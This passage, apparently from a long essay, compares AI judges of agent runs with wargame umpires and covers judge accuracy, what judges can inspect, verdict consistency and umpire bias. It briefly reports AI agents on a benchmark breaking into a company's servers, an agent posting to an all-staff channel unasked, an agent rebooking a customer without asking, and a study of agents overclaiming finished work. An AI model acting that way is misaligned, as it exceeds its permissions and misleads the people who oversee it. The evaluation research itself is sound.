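Lù and colleagues selected the hardest items by having three other models judge each item eight times and keeping those with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24. On the 683 easier items, GPT-5.5 scored 92.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.6 per cent. The bad runs are all near misses, so the results are weak evidence of how well judges recognise ordinary failures such as crashing or repeating the same steps. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

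Harmful side effects seem to be the judges' worst weakness. In one run, the agent posted to an all-staff channel, which the instruction did not call for, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run. GPT-5.5 correctly failed it, but across the whole benchmark it correctly labelled only 24.1 per cent of runs with a bad side effect. This measure also counts a miss when the judge fails the run but names the wrong type of mistake, and GPT-5.5 was much better at rejecting these runs than at explaining what was wrong with them. On the hardest items, it wrongly passed only about 30 of the 301 bad runs, so even if all 30 had side effects, it failed at least 77 of the 107 runs with side effects.

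AgentHorizon has no human score for comparison, because Lù and colleagues did not measure how often two people agreed. People evidently found some cases difficult too. Annotators made 850 recordings to satisfy their instructions, but reviewers could not resolve their doubts about 327 of them and dropped those as examples of success.

### What the judge can inspect

Lù and colleagues also tested a judge with some of the evidence withheld. Given the instruction and the final screenshot, but not the earlier screenshots or the list of actions, the judge scored 49.1 per cent, no better than guessing. It scored 57.7 per cent with the instruction and all the actions but no screenshots. A judge therefore needs to see the intermediate steps of long computer tasks.

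The banking study compares four judges that get different access to the same work. The agents had produced spreadsheets, slides and documents, and the two bankers checked each criterion in the original files before the senior reviewer settled the final verdict. Dücker and colleagues then ran each judge three times using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. They repeated the test on a private set of personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages. These are the shares of criteria on which each judge differed from the human verdict:

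| Judge | What it inspects | Banking | Personal assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files and tools, in whatever order it chooses | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | The agent's trajectory, but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

AutoRubric, which could not open the finished files, made more errors than Gandalf, which could. The difference on banking is only two points, though, and Dücker and colleagues could not establish a clear difference in either false passes or false fails. AutoRubric did nearly as well as Gandalf at checking whether a figure was correct, because the trajectory records the agent typing it. The gap was wider on accounting conventions, where AutoRubric was wrong on 16.2 per cent of criteria and Gandalf on 10.9 per cent.

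Archipelago shows more clearly that a judge can make mistakes when it cannot see the relevant evidence. The judge did well on banking, where most of the evidence was in the documents. On the personal-assistant tasks, it wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 criteria that people had passed. Many of those criteria depended on something outside the files, such as whether the agent had sent a message.

Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the banking files and still made the most errors, so file access is not enough. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *VERIHARNESS*, where a model chose the best of ten attempts at a task. When the model had files, tools, a procedure for checking disputed claims and written checking skills, its choices scored just over four points higher on average than a single attempt. A judge with only the same files and tools achieved about half that gain.

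Tools can improve one judge and make another worse. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5 improved from 68.6 to 80.9 per cent when it could search the recording instead of receiving it all at once. Qwen 3.6 27B fell from 77.6 to 70.4 per cent, and to 51.2 per cent in different agent software. An agentic judge sees only what it opens, and GPT-5.5 opened an average of about 12 screenshots per recording, so it had to pick the right ones.

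Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf, which is a reason to be careful with a ranking that puts it first. However, another team independently developed RewardKit, a judge with a similar design, and it was almost as accurate in the same tests. This result supports letting a judge explore the files freely, although the four judges in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature.

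The bankers agreed with each other on 92.1 per cent of the criteria, a kappa of 0.82. Whenever they disagreed, one of them must have differed from the final verdict, so on average each banker was wrong on at least 4 per cent of criteria. Gandalf, which ran on a cheap model, had an error rate of 9.2 per cent, up to about twice a banker's. It comes fairly close to replacing a second expert on work that experts have already broken down into specific questions. It was least accurate on visual presentation and on figures that had to match across files, with error rates of about 15 or 16 per cent.

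### Criteria written by experts

*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) mainly examines how much it matters who writes the judging criteria. In one test, agents turned real design files into working web pages. Four experienced programmers wrote instructions for the work and criteria for judging it. They tried to describe events that a judge could find in the record, such as the agent creating a file of standard colours and fonts before building the page's components.

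Three AI judges from different companies scored 92 runs, first with eight criteria written by a language model and then with four written by the experts. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 0.46 to 0.60, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences in scores more than small ones. Expert authorship may well have helped, but the experts also halved the number of criteria, and Gupta and Chandwani did not test the two changes separately.

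AI judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people. A human expert compared pairs of finished pages 135 times without knowing which agent had made them. On individual runs, the expert's kappa with the AI judges was only 0.08 for scores of the finished page and 0.06 for scores of the process. The low agreement on process is less surprising, because the expert had not judged the process. The low agreement on finished pages is more worrying, although a single expert's taste is a weak standard.

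The AI judges and the expert agreed more about the agents overall. Both ranked Google's Gemini agent below Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but the AI judges also ranked one of those two above the other, while the expert showed no clear preference between them. In a separate test on educational videos and presentations, an AI judge and human experts both ranked Anthropic's agent first, but they agreed on only about half of the 275 individual comparisons. Gupta and Chandwani suspect that the judge gave too much credit for polish and too little for accurate content. A developer could use such a judge to spot a large difference between agents, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a particular page or video is good enough.

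Putting expert knowledge in the judge's instructions may add little if the criteria already contain it. Dücker and colleagues gave Gandalf a general guide to banking conventions and inspection, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. Many of the criteria already stated the expected value, so the judge could check them without knowing much about banking. The guide made Gandalf slightly stricter, so it found more of the unmet criteria but also wrongly failed more of the met ones.

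### Choosing the model

Bankers had passed 66.3 per cent of the criteria, so a judge that passed everything would be right about two-thirds of the time. Dücker and colleagues therefore compared models by how well they found unmet criteria, using a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × unmet criteria found ÷ (2 × unmet criteria found + false fails + false passes)

With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf correctly failed about 716 of the 831 unmet criteria, wrongly passed 115, and wrongly failed 111 that the work had met. This gives an F1 of (2 × 716) ÷ (2 × 716 + 111 + 115) = 0.864. F1 varied much more across eight models, from 0.719 to 0.895, than it did when the number of criteria Gandalf graded in a session changed, from 0.858 to 0.880.

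Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.892, while its successor GPT-6.1-Sol had 0.849, not much below Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-6.1-Sol and Gemini 3 Flash made very different mistakes. GPT-6.1-Sol gave about 92 fewer false passes and 155 more false fails, so Gandalf passed about 56 per cent of the criteria with it, compared with 66 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. An agent's score could fall by ten points because the evaluator switched to a judge with a similar F1.

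Using smaller models as judges saves money but changes many verdicts. Looram and colleagues had five large models and five small ones judge the same criteria. The small models cost about 5 per cent as much, and the two groups' majority verdicts agreed 83.7 per cent of the time on average. This comparison did not include experts, so it cannot show how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

### Language models as umpires

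*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes an early attempt to automate free adjudication. In its open-source software, Snow Globe, language models play the sides and another model, called the control, acts as umpire. Each side writes a plan without seeing the other's. The control then combines the plans into a story of what happens over the next month or year, following instructions that end with "Include unexpected consequences." It has no combat tables or scoring criteria.

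Hogan and Brennen tried this on a crisis between two invented countries, running each combination of leaders 20 times. War broke out in 1 of the 20 runs when both leaders wanted to avoid it at all costs, and in 14 when both were willing to fight for their aims. The results changed sensibly with the leaders' attitudes, but no expert checked whether the umpire's rulings were plausible, and Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact probabilities.

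The control sometimes repeated itself or invented plans that the players had not made. Hogan and Brennen argue that some invention is essential, because an umpire has to describe events that nobody planned. A grader doesn't need to invent anything, and if it does, it may credit an agent with work the agent never did.

The US Army War College gave a language model a more limited job in a few seminars during academic year 2026. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield describe the trial in War Room, the college's online journal. The seminars played Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The college's earlier games had strict rules and slow adjudication, and the instructors wanted students to spend their time planning instead.

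On each turn, the student teams brief the instructors and hand in a written plan, usually five to ten pages. The instructors discuss the main results, then give the language model both plans, the scenario book and material from the college's courses. The model checks where the plans conflict, recommends an outcome, and drafts a timeline of events and an intelligence report for the students. When large forces fight, the instructors decide the result and the model estimates the losses. In the model's account of one Chinese assault, a southern landing failed and two amphibious brigades lost about 70 per cent of their strength.

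For the first trial, the instructors did not tell the model how to choose between the plans. It chose to compare how each plan balanced risk against decisive action, how well it combined different kinds of forces and how it worked with allies. These criteria mostly matched what the college teaches, perhaps because the model had the course material.

The instructors considered the trial a success, but they had to correct invented details and review every report before students saw it. They also repeatedly had to look up basic facts, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield recommend agreeing on these figures beforehand to speed up rulings and give competitive students less reason to complain. The work became more efficient with each turn, but the three do not compare the results with those of instructors working alone. The trial is good evidence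 that umpires find a language model useful, but not that it can rule well by itself.

In a November 2025 NATO experiment, AI ran a whole wargame alone. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the AI produced a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. In a later test, where it worked alongside people, staff gave it the rules in a structured format and it followed them much better. As with the criteria for judging web pages, having people write the rules carefully seems to have improved the results.

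Claims about the speed of AI judges are easier to find than tests of their accuracy. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory that works for the US military, has connected language models to a combat simulation. AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that the tool produces adjudication results in about a minute, while older methods could take months. Small Wars Journal reports that AI cut adjudication in US Air Force exercises from hours to minutes. Faster rulings let players try more plans, but may leave umpires less time to notice a bad ruling.

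### What an umpire knows that a judge does not

Epstein's comparison of free adjudication with holistic grading suggests that an AI judge is a kind of expert umpire. A strong model has broad knowledge and can read a long record faster than any person, but an umpire also knows the particular game. He has usually seen both sides' orders, knows where the hidden forces are and remembers his earlier rulings. At the War College, he has also listened to the students explain their plans.

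A judge that receives only Lena Fischer's refund run has much less information. It cannot ask her whether she was happy to find her own flight, or ask the agent why it didn't push for the Saturday one. It may not have been told what the airline expects beyond the written policy. It also has no record of whether other agents found her a better solution, or whether it passed a similar refund yesterday.

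Evaluators can give the judge some of this information, including the simulated customer's hidden instructions, the airline's policy and examples of earlier rulings. They can also show it several attempts at the same task. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that when the attempts disagreed on a point, at least one was right 74 per cent of the time. A judge that saw only one attempt might never have considered the correct answer. But when all ten attempts agreed, they were wrong 34 per cent of the time, so comparing attempts with each other cannot replace checking them against outside evidence.

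An expert's experience is harder to give to an AI judge. Nguyen's review of an AI-written paper drew partly on his experience of which approaches fail. A judge with a search tool could look up published methods, but it would have no information about failed experiments that nobody had written up unless Nguyen first added them to the criteria. An AI judge can therefore do much of the work of applying an expert's standard, but someone with enough knowledge still has to set that standard.

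More memory would not necessarily make a model a good umpire either. Wargamers writing in War on the Rocks warn that language models confidently invent details, particularly over long games. Human umpires make mistakes too, but players can challenge them in the discussion after the game. An AI judge can write down its reasons, but GPT-5.5's trouble naming side effects suggests that those reasons may be wrong even when the verdict is right.

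Some of an umpire's knowledge would be out of place in a judge. The War College instructors knew what their students needed to practise, and sometimes changed an outcome so that the students had to deal with a problem such as recovering a disabled ship. That may be good teaching, but a benchmark score would mean little if the judge changed it to teach the agent something.

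## Whether the same work gets the same verdict twice

The War College instructors sometimes changed an outcome on purpose. A judge can also give the same work a different verdict on another day for no reason. The judge's noise floor is how often this happens. Epstein measured it by having AI judges rule more than once on his 378 player actions.

### One action, two rulings

The actions come from nine games of a scripted exercise about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, deal with the aftermath. Each game has 42 actions. The nine games cover every combination of three standards of evidence and three sequences of dice rolls, so much of the text recurs across games.

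A player proposes an action, claims a chance of success and lists arguments for and against it. The adjudicator then sets a difficulty and a bonus, which can be negative. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the difficulty. The exercise's rulebook calculates the difficulty from the player's claim:

difficulty = (100 − claimed percentage) ÷ 5 + 1

The bonus is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, limited to 3 in either direction, plus an adjustment for the player's resources.

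In Epstein's example from earlier, the claim of 60 per cent gives a difficulty of 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, so a roll of 10 plus a bonus of 2 succeeds. In its free ruling, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set the difficulty at 12 with no bonus, so the same roll of 10 fails.

The action succeeds on a roll of 7 or more under the rulebook, a 70 per cent chance, but Gemini's ruling requires at least 12, which reduces the chance to 45 per cent. The outcome differs only on rolls of 7 to 11. On any other roll, the disagreement doesn't appear in the results, so counting changed outcomes understates how much the rulings differ.

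Epstein kept each action's original roll and compared four methods:

- **Rigid:** the rulebook sets the difficulty and the bonus.
- **Semi-rigid:** an AI judge starts from the rulebook's numbers and may adjust them.
- **Free:** an AI judge sets both numbers and treats the player's odds as one more claim to assess.
- **Panel:** four AI judges from different developers rule separately, with the same instructions as a free judge, and the median decides.

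The panel takes the median of the judges' chances of success, not of their difficulties, because judges can set different difficulties and bonuses but arrive at the same chance. On one action, the four judges set difficulties of 14, 11, 17 and 12 and bonuses of 3, 3, 9 and 6. The resulting chances were 50, 65, 65 and 75 per cent, with the second and third judges agreeing even though their difficulties were six points apart. The panel's ruling was 65 per cent.

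### What changed on a second run

The main comparison used two judges, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These are the shares of outcomes that changed:

| Change | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| One judge replaces the other | 7.7% | 17.5% |

Free adjudication raised the noise floor by 13.0 points for Opus and 7.4 points for Gemini. Opus changed more outcomes under free adjudication in all nine games. Gemini did so in six games and changed the same number in the other three.

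The direction is not surprising, since a judge who starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. But Opus was more consistent than Gemini even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings, compared with 92.9 per cent for Gemini, so copying the rulebook does not fully explain the consistency. Opus seems to have made similar adjustments each time.

Switching judges changed more outcomes than rerunning either judge, but most of the changes were noise. Two identical judges would disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with itself, so Epstein subtracts the average of the two self-disagreement rates. This leaves a difference of 3.3 percentage points under semi-rigid adjudication and 2.8 under free adjudication. Either difference could still be zero under a cautious calculation that leaves out one game at a time. A developer using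 free adjudication who switched judges and saw 17.5 per cent of verdicts change might blame the new model, although rerunning the old one would have changed nearly as many.

The software around the judge raises the same difficulty. Running Opus inside an agent program instead of sending it a direct request changed 14.6 per cent of outcomes under free adjudication. At least as many changed when Opus judged the same work again in the same program.

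The second runs took place six weeks after the first, and Epstein did not fix the exact versions of the models or record their settings. Some of the measured noise could therefore come from updates to the models. Such updates don't explain the gap between the methods well, though, because the runs were six weeks apart under both methods.

### Forty changes and eight extra passes

The panel reversed the rulebook's outcome on 40 of the 378 actions, even though their overall pass rates were similar. The rulebook passed 271 actions (72 per cent) and the panel passed 279 (74 per cent).

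If x is the number of fails that became passes and y is the number of passes that became fails, then x + y = 40 and x − y = 8. Adding the two equations gives 2x = 48, so 24 fails became passes and 16 passes became fails. The total is 271 + 24 − 16 = 279.

The changes did not always balance. Gemini's free rulings reversed 44 of the rulebook's outcomes, with 12 fails becoming passes and 32 passes becoming fails, so the total number of passes fell by 20. A stable total is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are stable.

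Epstein never ran the panel a second time, so nobody knows how many of its 40 changes would recur. For the two single judges under free adjudication, their own noise would produce about a little over half of the difference from the rulebook. A median of four judges should be steadier than one judge, but the experiment did not test this. Removing one member and taking the median of the other three changed 3.8 per cent of outcomes, which shows that no single member controlled the panel. This check reused the existing rulings, so it did not test whether the judges would rule the same way again.

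Evaluators would find an inconsistent judge easier to live with if it warned them which verdicts were doubtful. Epstein expected disagreement within the panel to serve as that warning:

| Gap between the most and least generous judge | Actions | Outcomes that differed from the rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 points | 44 | 9.1% |
| 15 to 35 points | 248 | 10.9% |
| Over 35 points | 86 | 10.5% |

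The correlation between the size of the gap and a changed outcome was 0.02, which is practically zero. Epstein concludes that you can't tell which of the panel's rulings are fragile from its internal disagreement. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the table uses the same 40 differences from the rulebook, and a panel can differ from a rulebook consistently. To find out whether disagreement predicts unstable verdicts, someone would have to run the panel again and see which verdicts changed.

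The judges' confidence ratings didn't help either. Each panel member rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.4 counted as unsure. No rating in 1,511 rulings was that low. The average was 0.76 and the lowest was 0.56.

### How many rulings a conclusion rests on

Epstein checked whether the exercise's four published findings about how the incident might play out still held under a different adjudicator. One finding was that the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work. This depended on a single action succeeding in each game, and on 15 rulings across all nine games. It happened in six games under the rulebook and in six to nine under the AI adjudicators. The number changed every time the same AI adjudicator ruled again, rising once and falling three times.

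Another finding was that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents. They did so when a running total, to which 190 rulings contributed, crossed a threshold. This finding held in all nine games under every adjudicator's first run. Only one repeat, by Gemini under free adjudication, changed it, and only in one game.

Epstein proposes counting the rulings behind a conclusion before worrying about the quality of the judge. This is sensible, but the count does not fully explain how stable a finding is. A third finding rested on 11 rulings and a fourth on 76, yet neither ever moved by more than one game. A conclusion based on a few clear cases can be safer than one based on more cases that are all borderline. Epstein rightly calls the rule a hypothesis, since it is based on four findings.

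A second reading would also help with agent evaluations. Suppose a developer reports that an airline agent always asks before changing a booking, but only 15 of 500 test runs gave it a chance to change one without asking. A second reading of those 15 runs could overturn the claim without changing the overall success rate.

The experiment does not show which rulings were right, because the exercise has no correct answers and no human umpires ruled on the same actions. Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of those actions without seeing the AI's decisions, but this has not happened yet. The evidence comes from one exercise, nine games and two judges. The judges also had much less information than a human umpire would. They saw a briefing, the proposed action, the player's resources and their own earlier rulings, but not the full state of the game.

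Epstein founded the consultancy that built the exercise and sells wargames, and he discloses that it could profit if more people adopted wargaming methods. That is a good reason for someone else to replicate the study. The main result would probably hold, because judges with a starting point are likely to be more consistent than judges without one. The size of the difference is much less certain.

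### Judges of finished work

Other researchers have had AI judges assess the same finished work more than once, so only the verdicts could vary. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts. She ran the judge three times on the same day, using a fixed version of the model and setting its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero.

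Between any two runs, the overall score moved by about one point on a 100-point scale, but the outcome (a win for either model or a tie) changed on an average of 21.2 per cent of prompts. As with the panel, these changes mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

Most of the instability was in close cases. The judge's outcome changed on another run 43.4 per cent of the time when it had called a tie, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it had strongly preferred one answer. A close verdict therefore gives an evaluator some warning that the outcome may change, even though the judges in Epstein's panel never reported uncertainty.

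If a judge passes a piece of work with probability p, two of its verdicts on that work will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A noise floor of 15 per cent could therefore mean that the judge is slightly unreliable on every run, passing each about 92 per cent of the time, or that it is consistent on 70 per cent of runs and has an even chance of passing or failing each of the rest. Yorke's results are closer to the second case, so it makes sense to focus any extra checking on the close calls.

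Some judges are much more consistent than others. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that they changed between 0.13 and 9.7 per cent of their verdicts. Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers, possibly because cloud servers process requests in varying batches, which can slightly change rounding. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the same models at the top in every run, though neighbours in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. For the two least consistent judges, the models in the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

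Judges are often much more consistent when they answer narrow questions about an agent's work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an AI judge scored 556 checklist items three times and gave 553 of them the same label each time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 read 774 runs in which an agent had not looked at every file it was supposed to. The judge decided whether the agent admitted this, left it out or claimed to have finished. It read each run eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7 per cent of the time.

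These results fit the idea that a judge's verdicts vary less when it has less to decide, but they come from different models and tasks, so the wording of the question may not fully explain them. They do show that the noise floor of around 15 per cent in free adjudication is not a fixed property of AI judges.

Anyone repeating such a test also has to make sure that the judge scores the work again each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that 99.8 per cent of his first repeats were exact copies because the service connecting him to the models was returning saved replies. If he had not noticed, he would have measured a noise floor of almost zero.

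### Where the variation comes from

A score can change because of the judge, the choice of tasks or the day, and a noise floor measures only the variation from day to day. Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, measures each source separately by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Researchers can then use these variances to estimate how well a score would hold with other judges, tasks or occasions.

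Suppose an airline compares several customer-service agents. Some variation comes from real differences between the agents, which is what the airline wants to measure. The rest gets in the way:

- One agent may be good at refunds and bad at rebooking, so its rank depends on the tasks.
- One judge may like an agent's writing style, so its rank depends on the judge.
- A judge may favour an agent only on certain tasks.
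- The same judge may change its verdict on another occasion.

A judge who is equally harsh to every agent does not affect the comparison, because all the scores fall together.

Anand uses the theory to calculate the reliability of a comparison, where 1 means that all the variation in the final scores comes from real differences between the systems:

reliability = A ÷ (A + T/t + J/j + M/(t × j) + R/(t × j × r))

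A is the variance between agents. T, J, M and R are the variances from the four problems above, in the same order. The evaluation uses t tasks and j judges, and each judge scores everything r times.

With invented values of A = 4, T = 20, J = 1, M = 10 and R = 10, the airline could consider these designs:

| Tasks | Judges | Times each judge scores the work | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
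| 20 | 1 | 10 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.86 |

Repeating the verdicts ten times barely helps, because it reduces only the last source of error. Adding tasks helps much more, but with one judge it doesn't reduce J, so reliability cannot exceed 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80 however many tasks the airline adds. If the judge prefers an agent's style, that preference can affect the verdicts on the added tasks too.

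Anand measured this ceiling using about 350,000 judgments of chat answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, it was 0.80 for a single current judge scoring answers from 0 to 5. On three other sets it ranged from 0.83 to 0.93. When he included an older judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate, the MT-Bench ceiling fell to 0.60. In a smaller test, asking judges to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring them raised the ceiling to 0.99, but the order of the answers then affected the result. How an evaluator asks the question can therefore matter more than the number of judges.

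Epstein made a similar calculation for the chance of success assigned to an action in each ruling. The action accounted for 34.0 per cent of the variance, the method for 0.2 per cent, the choice of judge for 1.0 per cent, and the combination of method and judge for 5.6 per cent. The other 59.2 per cent was unexplained.

The small shares for method and judge mean only that neither made rulings much more generous on average. The choice of method or judge can still matter, since equally generous judges can pass different actions. Epstein's calculation uses one ruling for each combination of action, method and judge, so the unexplained part combines noise that would change on another run with lasting disagreements about particular actions. Including the repeated rulings would help separate the two.

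Scores in agent evaluations also vary because the agent may behave differently each time. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to customers by voice, differences between attempts at the same task made up 40.4 to 80.4 per cent of the variance in scores from AI judges. The judges' own inconsistency made up 5.5 to 37.5 per cent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that an agent's success rate could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used.

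A developer with a limited budget should therefore usually run the agent again before asking the judge to reread the same run. Each new run also gets a new verdict, so some of the judge's random error averages out. But only a different judge or a better question can reduce a judge's lasting preference for one agent.

### Experts who see the same case again

Human experts are inconsistent too, but researchers have rarely tested this by showing them the same case twice. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of professionals in medicine, psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business, and called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

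In one of the better tests, reported in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each, without telling them that they had compared the same pairs about seven months earlier. The examiners had to say whether the two prints came from the same finger, came from different fingers or could not support a conclusion. They repeated their decision on 90.0 per cent of pairs that matched and 85.9 per cent of pairs that did not. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", and the examiners were less consistent on comparisons they had rated difficult.

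The examiners changed 10 to 14 per cent of their decisions, a rate between those of Epstein's semi-rigid and free judges. This does not show that people are more consistent than free AI judges, because the examiners had a narrower question, could answer "inconclusive" and worked on pairs chosen to be hard. But if an AI judge changes one verdict in ten, a human expert would not necessarily do much better.

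Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of wargame umpires, even though arguments over free adjudication have often depended on whether umpires can be trusted. An organiser could easily run one by saving the orders and maps from a finished game and asking the same umpires to rule on them again a few months later.

More evidence exists on whether two experts agree with each other than on whether one expert gives the same work the same verdict twice. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, examiners exactly matched each other's conclusions 40.4 per cent of the time and repeated their own much more often. Most disagreements between examiners were about how strongly to state a conclusion, and they directly contradicted each other in 1.2 per cent of cases.

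In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to compare pieces of open-ended office work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. On these tasks, an AI judge that agreed with one professional 90 per cent of the time would be matching that person's taste more closely than other professionals usually do.

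Experts agree far more when they are told exactly what to check. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, uses criteria such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated range. Its human raters agreed on 99.8 per cent of verdicts. The people who wrote the criteria had already made the difficult decisions about what good work looks like, so the high agreement doesn't show that these raters were better experts than Patwardhan's graders.

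Scientists also agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts assessed comments that people and AI systems had written about published papers. The experts in each pair agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether a comment was correct, but only 59.9 per cent of the time on how significant it was. Because most comments were correct, the experts would often have agreed on correctness by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28.

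Experts can disagree by more than the effect researchers want to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated research by agents working with and without extra written guidance. The guidance appeared to raise quality by 0.39 points, while the experts' ratings of the same work differed by 0.67 points on average. The sample was small, but the problem is general. If a developer has one expert rate the old agent and another rate the new one, an apparent improvement may only reflect a difference between the experts.

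The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of patches that their own projects had already merged. Some may have changed their minds, and others may never have agreed with the colleague who merged the patch.

### Consistent mistakes

A fixed rule gives the same work the same verdict every time, whether or not that verdict is right. The rulebook in Epstein's exercise sets the difficulty from the player's own claim, so a player who claims an 80 per cent chance of success gets a difficulty of 5, while one who claims 60 per cent gets 9. If the first player is merely overconfident, the rule will still give them the lower difficulty every time.

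Some of this also applies to semi-rigid adjudication, where the difficulties Gemini set closely followed the players' claims. The correlation was −0.93, compared with −0.31 when Gemini ruled freely. (It is negative because a higher claim means a lower difficulty.) Part of Gemini's consistency therefore came from relying on a number the player supplied. Whether that improved its rulings depends on how honest and well informed the players were, which the experiment did not measure.

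Evaluators can also make a judge more consistent by making it less discriminating. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, and dropped some of its other instructions, its noise floor fell from 21.2 to 5.6 per cent, but the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 per cent. A judge that called every comparison a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives a similar example of a judge that always picks the first answer. Its verdicts would be perfectly repeatable but would not depend on what the answers said.

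Adding judges and tasks can make results much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Anand tested AI judges on news summaries that three human experts had also rated. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and fifty articles raised reliability, or how consistently the judges reproduced their own ranking of the summarising systems, from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

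Part of that gap comes from the experts' own inconsistency. Relative to the real differences between systems, the experts disagreed about which systems were better roughly three to five times as much as the AI judges did. This result covers only one quality of one type of summary, so it is weak evidence about experts in general. But it means that an AI judge can be more consistent than the experts researchers check it against and still make mistakes those experts would notice.

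Repeating the judgment can even make a mistake look more certain. Suppose a judge sees the run in which the agent rebooked Lena Fischer without asking, and wrongly passes it nine times out of ten. If the developer takes the majority of five verdicts, the run will pass about 99 per cent of the time, because the occasional correct verdict is usually outvoted.

Having an inconsistent expert judge the same work twice can expose some of their mistakes. When Ulery and colleagues retested fingerprint examiners on matching prints they had wrongly declared to be from different fingers, the examiners repeated the error only 30 per cent of the time. The other 70 per cent of errors would have shown up as changed decisions that someone could investigate. A fixed rule repeats all its errors, so running it twice exposes none of them.

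## Bias and the power of whoever adjudicates

A judge with a consistent bias will look reliable in any test that only checks whether it repeats its verdicts. Wargamers have a particular reason to worry about this, because an umpire's bias can affect both a ruling and what the players learn about it. Stephen Downes-Martin of the U.S. Naval War College argued against the idea of the neutral umpire at a conference in 2011 and again in a 2013 article, *Adjudication* (unrelated to the Australian course notes of the same name).

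### The umpire as the strongest player

Downes-Martin was writing about games on problems that nobody has experienced, such as information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict. His argument, as he set it out in the 2011 talk, runs roughly as follows:

1. In familiar kinds of battle, physics and records of past fighting tell umpires what could happen. In a new kind of conflict, umpires have no such guide.
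2. Umpires therefore decide what could happen, choose what did happen and control what each side finds out.
3. They understand the problem no better than the players do.
4. To steer the game towards the sponsor's questions, they have to guess how players will react. People cannot reliably predict even their own decisions under different information.
5. Umpires and their expert advisers tend to be older and more experienced, and such people are often overconfident about unfamiliar problems.
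6. They may think they already know the answer, be under career pressure and work in a field where nobody expects to reproduce a result exactly. Nearly all cases of scientific fraud involve these three conditions.

He concludes that the umpires are the dominant players, so analysts should study their decisions as closely as anyone else's. He also wants analysts to focus less on what players decided and more on the beliefs behind those decisions, because people tend to keep their beliefs even when new information contradicts them.

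Suppose Blue sends a submarine to sea as a warning and also offers talks. Red hears only about the submarine and takes it as preparation for an attack. An ordinary analyst would ask both teams what they were thinking. Downes-Martin would also ask the umpire why Red was not told about the offer. A nuclear wargame at the college in 2009 already compared the messages each side meant to send with those the other side received. It did not collect the same information from the umpires, though Downes-Martin thought this would be easy to add.

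### Testing the premises

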